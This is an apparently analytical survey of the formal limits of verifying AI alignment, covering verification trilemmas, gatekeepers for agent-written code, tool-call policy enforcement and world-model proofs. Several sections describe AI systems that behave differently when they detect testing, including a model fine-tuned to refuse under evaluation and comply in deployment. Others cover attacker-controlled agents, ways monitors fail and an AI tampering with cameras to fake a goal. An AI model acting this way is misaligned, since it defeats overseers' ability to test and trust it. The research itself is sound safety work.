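Ayushi Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can have all three of the following properties:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Generality: it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers all possible inputs, with no bound on them.
- Tractability: it finishes in polynomial time.

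The theorem quantifies over every system in a broad class of networks, as well as every input. Agarwal argues that any two of soundness, generality and tractability are possible together. Checking every linear region is sound and general but slow. Using a score learned from human approval is general and fast, but can certify a misaligned system. Agarwal proposes limiting the inputs to get soundness and tractability.

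Limiting the inputs is not enough to make verification fast, because Soltanalian's hard cases restrict every input to between 0 and 1. Agarwal's example runs in polynomial time only because the size of the network is also fixed. A verifier for networks of any size can be sound and fast if it may answer "unknown" for some safe networks, but then it doesn't meet the other half of generality, which requires every aligned system to pass.

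A more serious problem with the proof of the trilemma is that two of its conditions contradict each other under Agarwal's own definitions. One is that alignment is semantic, so two networks that compute the same function must be equally aligned. The other is that some networks compute the same function but differ in alignment. No notion of alignment can meet both conditions, so the theorem as stated applies to nothing. Agarwal supports the second condition with cases such as a game-playing agent that trained on levels where the coin was always at the end, and learned to run to the end instead of to the coin. That agent matches a well-trained one on the training levels but behaves differently once someone moves the coin, so the two do not compute the same function.

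Agarwal also assumes that a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, but a verifier can read the network's weights. If the last layer of a dosing network caps its output at 10 mg, a verifier can tell from that layer alone that the cap holds for infinitely many inputs.

The argument from computational difficulty still holds. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time procedure can correctly decide, for every network of this kind, whether it satisfies a simple numerical limit. This is enough to rule out having all three properties for such limits, without assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. For transformers with unlimited precision or unlimited written reasoning, Agarwal relies on Rice's theorem, which needs no unproved assumption. Developers can still prove properties of particular networks, accept some "unknown" answers, or estimate failure rates statistically.

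### Rulebooks for programs that agents write

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. Rice's theorem is relevant because the assistant may submit any program, with no limit on running time, in a language that can express every computation. A rulebook is a finite set of rules under which every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

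For a rule such as "never email a chart to an outsider", a verifier can confirm every violation by running the program until it sends the email. But no sound verification method can certify every safe program, because a program that hasn't sent the email yet may still send it later. If the rule is that published output must not depend on a secret, or that the program must eventually answer every request, no sound method can confirm all the violations or certify all the compliant programs. For example, if a program is run with two different secrets and one published report is shorter so far, the verifier can't always tell whether that run has stopped, which would reveal a dependence on the secret, or is just slower.

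A single program can also be difficult to verify. Pérez-Acle describes one that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

Pérez-Acle also proves a result about length that is similar to Hasan's, except that it depends on safety. For any sound rulebook, one can write a program that searches the rulebook for evidence that the program itself is safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would break the rule, which a sound rulebook doesn't allow. The search therefore never succeeds, so the program is safe but the rulebook can't certify it. The program is longer than the rulebook's checking code by only a fixed amount, 938 to 949 characters in four tests. Replacing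 "safe" with "unsafe" makes the theorem false, because a rulebook can confirm every program that performs the forbidden action.

With a time limit of T steps, all these questions become decidable, but a checker that is always right must spend nearly T steps on some programs. For those programs, checking the code takes about as long as running it in a sandbox. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The proof does not rely on any unproved assumption about complexity, so the events of October 2026 do not affect it.

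The theorem still allows useful gatekeepers. A gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden one. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, works this way and rejects some safe programs. Hard cases also seem rare unless someone designs them. Pérez-Acle found that about 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and that running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe program among those whose status could be determined.

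Pérez-Acle also advises rule writers to require something visible, such as a call to an audit system before any other action, because a finite record can confirm it. Compliance then becomes provable, but only because the rule now requires a different property. A program can call the audit system and then email the chart, so the new property doesn't cover that harm unless the audit blocks the email. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the forbidden operation in the theorem is a specified event and not a model of harm.

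### Different systems that pass the same tests

Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can read the code. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what an evaluator can learn from behavior alone. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes only a finite set of interaction histories.
2. The AI system may respond to signs that it is being tested.
3. Two candidate systems behave identically on the tested histories and differently on others.

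Therefore, no test based on those histories can distinguish the two systems. If both systems choose each action with the same probability at every tested point, each possible set of test results has the same probability for both. This result depends mostly on the third assumption. The theorem's main contribution is to state precisely what passing a test does not establish.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a 10 × 10 grid containing lava. Visible guardrails always surround a bridge during testing, but appear only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Each agent made 100,000 runs under each condition.

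| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to output "refuse" when the system prompt signals an evaluation and "comply" when it signals deployment. The model did so every time on new requests. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the signals, only 15.9% of the outputs were correct, and Santos-Grueiro concluded that the model followed a different policy in about 84% of cases. That conclusion is too strong, because two-thirds of the outputs contained neither label. The experiment shows that a developer can train this behavior on purpose, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

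A second result limits how much a system's behavior can change between testing and deployment. If everything the system observes carries I nats of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits) about whether it is being tested or deployed, the probability of any action can differ by at most √(2I) between the two. At 0.005 nats, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. At 0.5 nats or more, the formula allows any difference, and tests that the system can always recognize carry about 0.69 nats. Evaluators can therefore learn more from tests that closely resemble real use than from a larger number of recognizable ones. In the grid, hiding the guardrails in half of the tests would have exposed the second agent within a few runs.

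## Rules over the tool calls of language model agents

A gatekeeper can check each email just before a program sends it, even though nobody can determine in general what a program will do. Developers of AI agents apply the same idea to other actions. A language model only produces text, so an agent acts by writing a tool call, a structured request such as send_email(recipient, subject, body). The harness then runs the corresponding software and returns the result. Safety verification then applies to the sequence of calls.

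### The case for checking calls

Tool calls suit verification. Each one is a separate event with a name and arguments of known types, so a rule can refer to "the recipient" without anyone finding a recipient variable inside a neural network. The harness can log every call exactly as it ran, which makes the simulation condition easier to meet than it is for aircraft or patients. As long as nothing bypasses the harness, an agent cannot change a database or move money without a call. The harness can also check each call against a rule before it takes effect and refuse calls that break the rule.

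In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) turned written customer-service policies into rules that ordinary code checks in about 3 microseconds per call. The code uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule such as "the customer must confirm" by asserting that the customer did. In a simulated airline, 66.3% of an unrestricted agent's calls that change records violated the tested policy clauses, compared with 2.6% when the rules were in force.

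These rules do not cover what an agent tells a customer, because a reply is not a tool call. Types also help little when a tool is too general. A call that runs any program the agent writes can have almost any effect, so checking it means judging whole programs again. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched off a tool of this kind for every agent they compared when they tested their policy engine on long tasks.

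### Events, logic and atoms

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) divides an agent specification into three parts: a model of what the agent does, a logic for stating properties of that model, and atoms, which are the basic functions and predicates of the domain.

One proposal is to model an agent's behavior as a log of events, which requires someone to choose which events the log includes. Suppose it records only reading and sending emails, and the rule allows a reply to any address that accepts replies. An agent that leaks a password between reading and replying still complies with the rule, because the log has no event for the leak. One remedy is to forbid every action that the behavior model does not explicitly allow.

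Whether a run satisfies a rule can also depend on how the run is logged. Suppose a rule forbids acquiring a file twice without a release in between, and an agent that holds a file delegates work on it to a sub-agent. The log satisfies the rule if it records the first agent's release before the sub-agent starts, but violates it if it records the release after the sub-agent finishes. Barke and Murali conclude that engineers must define how runs are converted to logs as carefully as they define the rule itself.

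The choice of logic determines how a rule can combine events. Temporal logic can express the rule that an agent must authenticate a customer before retrieving the customer's order, while a rule that sets a budget requires arithmetic. Barke and Murali care more about the algorithms available for a logic than about how much it can express, since anyone who only wants to convey a rule can write it in English.

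The atoms in these rules range from arithmetic to predicates such as "rotten food", which a language model may have to judge. Barke and Murali think language models have made such predicates easy to evaluate, but that the results are hard to trust.

### Who counts as an outsider?

Take the rule "do not send customer data to outsiders" at an insurance company. In temporal logic it could read:

G((send(m, r) ∧ customer_data(m)) → ¬outsider(r, m))

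An example rule is that whenever the agent sends a message containing customer data, the recipient is not an outsider with respect to that message. The log records the "send" events and the logic provides the rule's structure, but neither determines who is an outsider.

An engineer could define an outsider as anyone whose address is outside the company's domain, or as anyone not authorized to see the record in the message.

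| Message | Outsider = address outside the company domain | Outsider = not authorized for this record |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's claim file, sent to her private address at her request | blocked | allowed |
| The same file, sent to a salesperson at the company with no role in the claim | allowed | blocked |

The formula is the same in both columns, and an engineer could prove that the harness enforces it under either definition. If the harm is people seeing records they have no right to see, the proof with the domain definition is misleading, because the salesperson still gets the file even though the proof excludes many other disclosures.

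The second definition is closer to how people think about privacy. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) formalized norms that depend on whom the information is about, how it travels, and what happened before and after. But the second definition is harder to implement. Checking a domain takes one text comparison, while checking authorization requires knowing which record a message draws on and who may see that record today. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists participants' identities among the deployment facts that rules depend on and that need validation. If a claims handler leaves a case on Monday and the access list is not updated until Friday, the predicate is wrong for four days even though its formula has not changed.

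"Customer data" needs a definition too. One of Barke and Murali's example rules forbids external messages that derive from a source labeled confidential. A diagnosis that a customer types into a chat has no such label unless someone has labeled the chats.

Yu and colleagues' airline rules contain an error of this kind. The policy says basic economy flights cannot be modified, but it lets passengers change cabin. The rule blocks every call to the flight-update tool for a basic economy booking, including those that change only the cabin. In a sample of refusals, all 15 under this rule were attempts to change only the cabin, and at least four should have gone through. The researchers' separate, hand-written rules have the same error, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it.

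### From written policies to logic

Companies usually write their policies in ordinary language, and many researchers now use language models to translate them into formal rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. The review found that the leading models' translations into temporal logic were grammatically correct more than 90% of the time but often changed the original meaning.

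Dantas and colleagues' clearest numbers come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were grammatical, but only 24.8% were correct in meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. These figures are weak evidence about current models and policies, because GPT-4o is old and a planning problem describes a starting point and a goal, not things an agent must never do. Dantas and colleagues give the figures their lowest certainty rating.

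More recent work suggests that language models can now reliably write rules with valid grammar. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 translated 607 written policies into rules that all compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. Checking the rules' meaning was less mechanical, with two AI agents cross-checking every rule and people reviewing 100. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) similarly uses a deterministic program to check grammar, types and contradictions, and a language model to judge whether the rules reflect the original instructions.

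*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that a translation of a written policy into a formal one is correct when the two authorize the same actions in every state the deployed system can reach. No program can make this comparison directly, because someone must interpret the written policy to determine what it authorizes, and a company's policy doesn't come with an official checker as a contest problem does.

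Some errors are easier to find, and Yu and colleagues catch them by comparing the names of tools and arguments, without using a language model. For example, a shop's policy told the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation, and the language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so the agent would never have violated the policy, but only because it could not have used any tool. Yu and colleagues had to repair or reject 29 of 79 proposed rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop.

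Another rule passed all of these checks and was still wrong. A telephone company's policy required checking that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule on recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Because this method counts refusals, it can find rules that refuse too much but not rules that refuse too little, such as the domain rule that failed to stop the email to the salesperson.

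### Does blocking unsafe calls lead to safe completion?

Dantas and colleagues also report that monitors which check calls as an agent runs give guarantees only for single steps or short horizons. But if a rule forbids certain sequences of calls, a monitor that keeps a record of past calls can enforce it over a run of any length by blocking each call that would complete a forbidden sequence. Such a monitor may still allow calls that lead to a dead end. In the simulated shop, a customer can modify an order only once, so an agent that changes the items first can no longer correct the delivery address. A monitor also can't confirm in advance that an agent will do something later, such as telling a customer about a disclosure.

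The survey's most prominent finding is that blocking unsafe calls may not lead agents to complete tasks safely. In one study, a verifier intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to the agents finding other unsafe routes after being blocked. They call this the "verifier tax" and rate the evidence as very uncertain because nobody has replicated it.

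The original study is *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which uses the term for the extra conversation and computing that verification requires. The researchers ran 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations on a benchmark called τ-bench. They used 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, and ran each three times with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements:

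1. The model makes its tool calls directly.
2. The same model also acts as a planner and as a verifier, which can reject a call and ask for a revision. The verifier has only general guidance.
3. The verifier also has the policy's rules.

After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went through anyway, but this happened in only 28 conversations. A script then searched the logs for three kinds of violation: changing records before verifying the customer's identity, acting without explicit confirmation, and using made-up identifiers. A completed task counted as safe only if the conversation contained no violation.

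| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, verifier with policy | Completed safely, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without a verifier, so blocking cannot have caused the low rate. The rate did not fall in any row, although Dantas and colleagues summarize the finding as enforcement reducing safe completion. Rejections also had little effect on whether agents finished. Across both arrangements with a verifier, agents completed 18.7% of tasks when the only problem was a rejection and 21.3% when there was no problem. Using a verifier took two to almost three times as many tokens.

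The 94.1% figure is for GPT-OSS-20B in retail and is calculated over proposals rather than conversations. If three proposals in a conversation are blocked and one gets through, the conversation adds three interceptions to the count but is still unsafe.

The low rates are more likely due to the verifier and the audit using different predicates. The verifier had instructions to approve every search for a customer's identity, since that is how an agent authenticates someone, but the audit counted a search as a violation if the agent had made up the details. Violations involving identifiers appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations and were the only kind the audit found there. A verifier could follow its instructions perfectly and still approve nearly all of these violations. Sah and colleagues recommend that code check whether each identifier came from an earlier tool result.

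Yu and colleagues got better results with rules written in code, using a later version of the benchmark and a different model. The share of runs that succeeded without violations rose from 32.4% to 47.6% for the airline and from 41.0% to 47.8% for the shop. Blocking unsafe calls can therefore accompany an increase in safe completions. The two studies checked for different violations, so their rates aren't comparable.

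The shop's improvement depends on the meaning of one atom, customer confirmation. The policy requires customers to confirm changes, but a "yes" might cover one change or every change the agent has just announced. If it covers all of them, the unrestricted agent was already at 47.1%, and the rules made almost no difference. The same reading lowers the airline agent's violation rate without rules from 66.3% to 36.8%, but the rules still improve its rate of safe completion.

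Agents also succeeded in some airline runs without changing any records. When Yu and colleagues tested another model, Llama-3.3-70B, under the rules, it succeeded in 117 of 250 runs but made only 28 calls that changed records, so it changed none in at least 89 of the successful runs. This is correct when a customer asks for something the policy forbids, but it doesn't show that an agent can carry out permitted changes under the rules.

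### Harm that belongs to no single call

Barke and Murali give the example of a shopping agent whose purchases each suit the user but together exceed the budget. The formal model can catch this only if its state includes whatever the rule depends on.

| Rule | What the state must record |
|---|---|
| Retrieve an order only after authenticating the customer | Earlier calls |
| Keep spending within the budget | A running total |
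| Send nothing derived from a confidential source to outsiders | Where each piece of data came from |
| Use medical information only for treatment | What the action is for |

History is the easiest of these to add, because the harness already logs it. In *ActPlane*, 28% of the 607 policies needed a condition about earlier events. Tiffany and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a request to refund whoever sent the user money last week. A list of allowed tools would have to permit send_money with any recipient and any amount. A policy can't fix the recipient in advance either, because the agent learns who it is only by reading the transactions. A policy with history can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount from that list.

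Tiffany and colleagues compared policies that take earlier calls into account with lists of allowed tools. They assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent, then checked whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. On 949 short cases, the history-based policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks, depending on the model, and the tool lists ruled out 83–87%. On 212 cases with longer tasks, the history-based policies ruled out 64.6% and the tool lists 32.4%.

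The policies only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed. Of the 97 short tasks, agents under policies with history completed one to five fewer than unrestricted agents, and those with tool lists completed up to two fewer. Many of the failures came from atoms that did not match the data. One policy checked for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Another blocked an update to a rent "standing order" because the bank had stored it as a one-time payment. Recorded facts can also go out of date. Barke and Murali mention a calendar agent that checks whether someone is free but doesn't schedule the meeting until much later, when the person may no longer be available.

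Data flow is harder to track because a language model can paraphrase what it has read. A cautious system can treat everything an agent writes after reading a customer's file as derived from that file. This catches paraphrases, but it also marks unrelated text as customer data.

Yu and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with a rule about where a call's target came from. In a simulated Slack workspace, one rule could never block anything because it checked a "recipient" argument that the tool didn't have. They replaced it with a rule against acting on any target the user had not named. Attacks that led to an executed call fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many legitimate tasks require an agent to find the target by reading, and the rule does not distinguish these tasks from attacks.

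Purpose is the hardest to define. The US health privacy law HIPAA lets hospital staff use medical information for treatment but not for gossip, and the call that opens the chart may be identical in both cases. Earlier formal work assumed that actions were already labeled with their purposes. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) proposed in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* that an action is for a purpose if the person performs it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose as well as possible. An auditor can then compare what someone did with the best plan for the purpose.

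This definition replaces an unexplained label with something an auditor can calculate, but someone must first model which actions lead to successful treatment and how likely they are to do so. Even then, the auditor may not be able to tell the purpose of a single action. Opening a patient's chart is a sensible first step both for treating the patient and for gossiping about them, so the auditor may have to wait for later actions.

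For an AI agent, the user's request can serve as the purpose. Tiffany and colleagues have a language model write a new policy for each task from the request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have altered. The policy can therefore allow send_money for a refund and forbid it when the user only wants a summary of the inbox. But no person reviews these policies, so with every task there is a new risk that the policy mistranslates the request. Code also can't exactly test some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, so a language model must judge them.

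Tiffany and colleagues don't try to judge the request itself. If the user asks the agent to delete a file and names the wrong one, the deletion complies with the policy.

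## Proofs relative to a model of the world

When a user names the wrong file and an agent deletes it, the call complies with the policy but the user loses the file. A property that rules out this loss has to describe what happens after the call. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes verifying AI systems against such properties. This requires a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, and the proofs hold only relative to that model.

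### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system comes with three components. The world model predicts how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can audit.

Engineers need a world model to verify relations between inputs and outcomes, such as "no patient goes into shock", rather than only relations between inputs and outputs, such as "the assistant never orders more than 10 mg". The closed-loop proofs about aircraft already verify outcomes, using a model of how two aircraft move.

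Describing a system's behavior by its outcomes in the world captures harm more directly than any description considered so far. People writing a rule about outputs must work out in advance which outputs lead to injuries, but if the rule is about outcomes, they can specify the injury and leave the verifier to find the outputs that cause it. The allergic patient, whom every check on the dosing rule missed, would be a counterexample to "no patient goes into shock", provided the world model includes allergies.

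In the formal definition, S is the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. The world model is a function

m: S × A → sets of probability distributions over O × S

The world model m takes the present state and the AI system's action and returns one or more distributions over the next observation and the next state. A policy chooses each action based on past observations and actions. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody is injured, and the verifier calculates or estimates this value.

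Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. This is a version of the simulation condition, which they state exactly for their most rigorous world models, as a "sound abstraction" of the laws of physics. But the requirement doesn't extend to harms that the specification leaves out. If a specification mentions only the amount of a drug in the blood, the world model may omit allergies and still meet the requirement. Which harms are covered therefore depends on the people who write the specification. Ideally, the specification should reflect risk criteria society has agreed on through deliberation.

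Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models and specifications on separate scales, so a project could have an excellent world model and a poor specification. World models range from none, through black-box simulators learned from data, to models verified against physics. Specifications range from none, through instructions that a black-box AI interprets, to a complete statement of everything humans might want. They acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable proxy for harm may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimizes for the proxy.

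### Allowing for ignorance

A world model can assign probabilities to events when their frequency is known. Otherwise, it can use nondeterminism, which means listing the possible behaviors without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must then check all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism for human behavior, which they doubt anyone could model both accurately and understandably.

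Suppose an infusion pump gives an excess dose once in 1,000 treatments, and a nurse who notices in time prevents any injury. The hospital accepts at most one injury in 5,000 treatments.

| Assumption about nurses | Injuries according to the model | Does the proof succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| They notice 90% of the time | 1 in 10,000 treatments | yes |
| They may or may not notice | up to 1 in 1,000 treatments | no |

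If nurses really notice only half the time, one treatment in 2,000 causes an injury, and the successful proof is wrong about this hospital. The nondeterministic model stays correct whatever the nurses do, but it can't be used to certify even a hospital where they notice 95% of the time.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this kind of caution sound overapproximation. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 can be accurate without being exact, and Ammann argues that safety needs accuracy first. One commenter on her post called it "risible" to suppose that such models could be both sound and informative enough to be useful. Achieving both is hard because, as the pump example shows, each behavior that the model allows for safety's sake makes the proof more likely to fail.

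The model may also be wrong in ways that nobody has allowed for. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if a policy provably satisfies the specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy satisfies the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An assistant that acts once a minute for a week takes 10,080 steps. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, this lower bound is only about 36%. Raising it to 99% would require an error rate of about one in a million.

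Someone must also justify the value of ε. Tests under ordinary conditions could underestimate ε, because a capable AI system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find ones that exploit the model's errors.

### Watching for a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want software to monitor the AI system in use for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and to disable the system if it finds any. Some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't safely stop at once, so they also need a trustworthy backup that can bring them to a safe state. Developers can also limit how long a certificate lasts and shut the system down when it expires, unless the system passes verification again.

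Ammann describes an arrangement that makes the proofs easier. An advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, more cautious one stands by as a backup. The verifier checks only a few steps ahead to make sure that the backup could still recover the situation, and the backup takes over before recovery becomes impossible. This removes the need to prove that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely.

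Monitoring can be useful even to someone who has a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor tests that model. The commenter who doubted sound overapproximation therefore went too far in saying that monitoring, though an excellent idea, was entirely pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. However, monitoring helps only if an error in the model affects the observations while recovery is still possible. A monitor on a pump can catch an unexpected flow rate within seconds. But if a laboratory ships a virus that the model wrongly classified as harmless, the first surprising observation may be an outbreak.

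### A machine that makes DNA

One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI system that screens DNA orders. For each sequence, the system would use a world model of how molecular structures relate to disease to verify that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) used this example to argue that strong guarantees against the major threats from AI are unlikely in the near term. No DNA synthesizer comes with a proof that it cannot make smallpox, and no drone with a proof that it cannot crash. Such proofs would be valuable even without AI, so Dickson takes their absence as evidence that they are impractical. The closest example he finds is the formal checking of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which looked for bugs in the program but did not prove that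 the landing would succeed. According to an analysis Dickson cites, even perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

Dickson also argues that biology and society have no complete set of rules from which to derive a proof. To predict precisely what a new virus does to people, one would have to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with the rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions. Researchers at Google needed years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Finally, a customer who receives a proof about a synthesizer can't easily tell whether it describes the actual machine, which might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor.

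Supporters answered that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than they had made. A commenter on Dickson's post pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose proving narrower properties, such as that a synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could design such a machine to be easy to verify, for example by making it check every order against a list or accept only sequences that a regulator has signed. The proof would then concern the machine and its software, and would not require simulating a human body.

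This reply makes the simulation condition much easier to meet but reduces harm coverage. The proof covers only the pathogens on the list, or whatever the regulator refuses to sign. A customer could order an altered virus that nobody has listed, or order a listed one in short pieces from several machines.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a second reply, based on known physics. They argue that the best current theories are completely accurate within certain domains, so one could prove a property relative to those theories and add a requirement that the system never leave those domains. They concede that the computations would be immense, and suggest building models in layers, as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. But the equations for atoms don't give anyone a usable rule for cells, which Dickson said was missing. They also don't specify which arrangements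 of atoms count as a disease.

Ammann replies that we could guarantee a virus won't infect a human without simulating a body. It would be enough to model how each protein the virus codes for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane, and show that no pair lets the virus in. We also wouldn't need to know the full starting conditions, as long as the real ones are among those the model allows. She accepts that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and that the wider screening system she imagines is beyond current capabilities.

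This is a good example of overapproximation, and it shows that one of the two conditions can hold without the other. If the model includes every surface protein and every way into a cell, the simulation condition holds for infection. But DNA can cause harm without infecting anyone. A virus that destroys wheat never has to enter a human cell, and Dickson mentions that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A proof that a sequence cannot get into human cells by itself covers neither case.

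Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model leaves a gap between specification and reality, because someone must then show that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would prefer researchers to put that effort directly into threat modeling, asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. He also thinks that verifying DNA as safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection by noting that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, but only for assumptions that somebody thought to write into the model.

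Proponents of this approach also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This inference is weak because the AI system needs to predict the results of its own plan, while the verifier needs a model that covers every plan the system might choose. The AI system's knowledge could also be in a form that nobody can read or audit.

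| Objection | Condition it concerns | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology has no complete rules | Simulation condition | A looser model that still includes every real step |
| Nobody can measure the starting state | Simulation condition | A set of starting states wide enough to include the real one |
| The proof may describe a different machine | Simulation condition | Inspection, and hardware that reveals tampering |
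| DNA can cause harm in ways nobody has listed | Harm coverage | A search for harmful cases that the specification allows |
| "Misinformation" has no clear definition | Harm coverage | Agreement on which cases count |
| Large neural networks are too big for verification tools | Neither | Faster tools, or a check on each output instead of the network |

Dickson gives misinformation as an example of a threat that would be even harder to model. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where its answers will end up. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and other domains that scientists understand well. But she also intends it for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and another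 commenter asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of that. For such systems, she proposes containment, in which people receive only verified outputs.

An AI system could still hide something harmful in details that the specification leaves open. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that no other solution meets the specification. The system could then convey at most one bit of information, by giving the solution or withholding it. This stops it from choosing the most harmful of several solutions that meet the specification, but the only one that does could still be harmful if the specification is wrong.

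Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help with modeling and specification before it was too late. Progress since then has been faster than even the supporters predicted. Still, when AI agents wrote models of existing software for Cheng and colleagues, every model needed repair. The repairs were possible only because each model could be compared with the program it described, and no such program exists for a virus or a city.

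### Smiling faces on camera

A specification about outcomes can turn into one about measurements if the world model is learned from sensor data. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes this problem. Suppose developers train a model to predict what cameras will record, and they take a prediction of smiling faces to mean that people will be happy. The model also predicts smiling faces if someone tampers with the cameras to show them. If tampering is easier than making people happy, an AI system that searches for actions that the model predicts will lead to recordings of smiling faces will choose tampering.

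ARC compares this to the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a number n is prime:

1. Pick a random whole number a smaller than n.
2. Find the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n.
3. If the remainder is a, the number passes.

Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail. For example, 15 fails with a = 2, because 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 2 on division by 15. But a few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. If a prime p doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p. For 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1 on division by any of these primes that doesn't divide a, which means a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If the prime does divide a, both remainders are 0. Since a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder on division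 by each of the three primes, they also do on division by 561.

A pass can therefore have two different causes. Suppose someone treats the test as the definition of "prime" and has a computer search for a prime from 558 to 562. None of those numbers is prime, but the search returns 561 because it passes the test. The same thing happens with the cameras when no available action makes people happy but some action fakes the pictures.

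Better tests for primes exist. The square of 67 is 4,489, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only positive numbers below it with this property, so 561 is not prime. The Rabin–Miller test looks for numbers like 67. But people had the Fermat test long before they had stronger ones, and ARC worries that AI developers could likewise have a good predictor but no efficient way to tell which cause lies behind a prediction. In that case, studying the predictor's internals wouldn't help either. ARC knows of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that are impossible to tell apart efficiently, but it gives only about a 20% chance that some general theorem rules out such cases and is strong enough to deal with sensor tampering.

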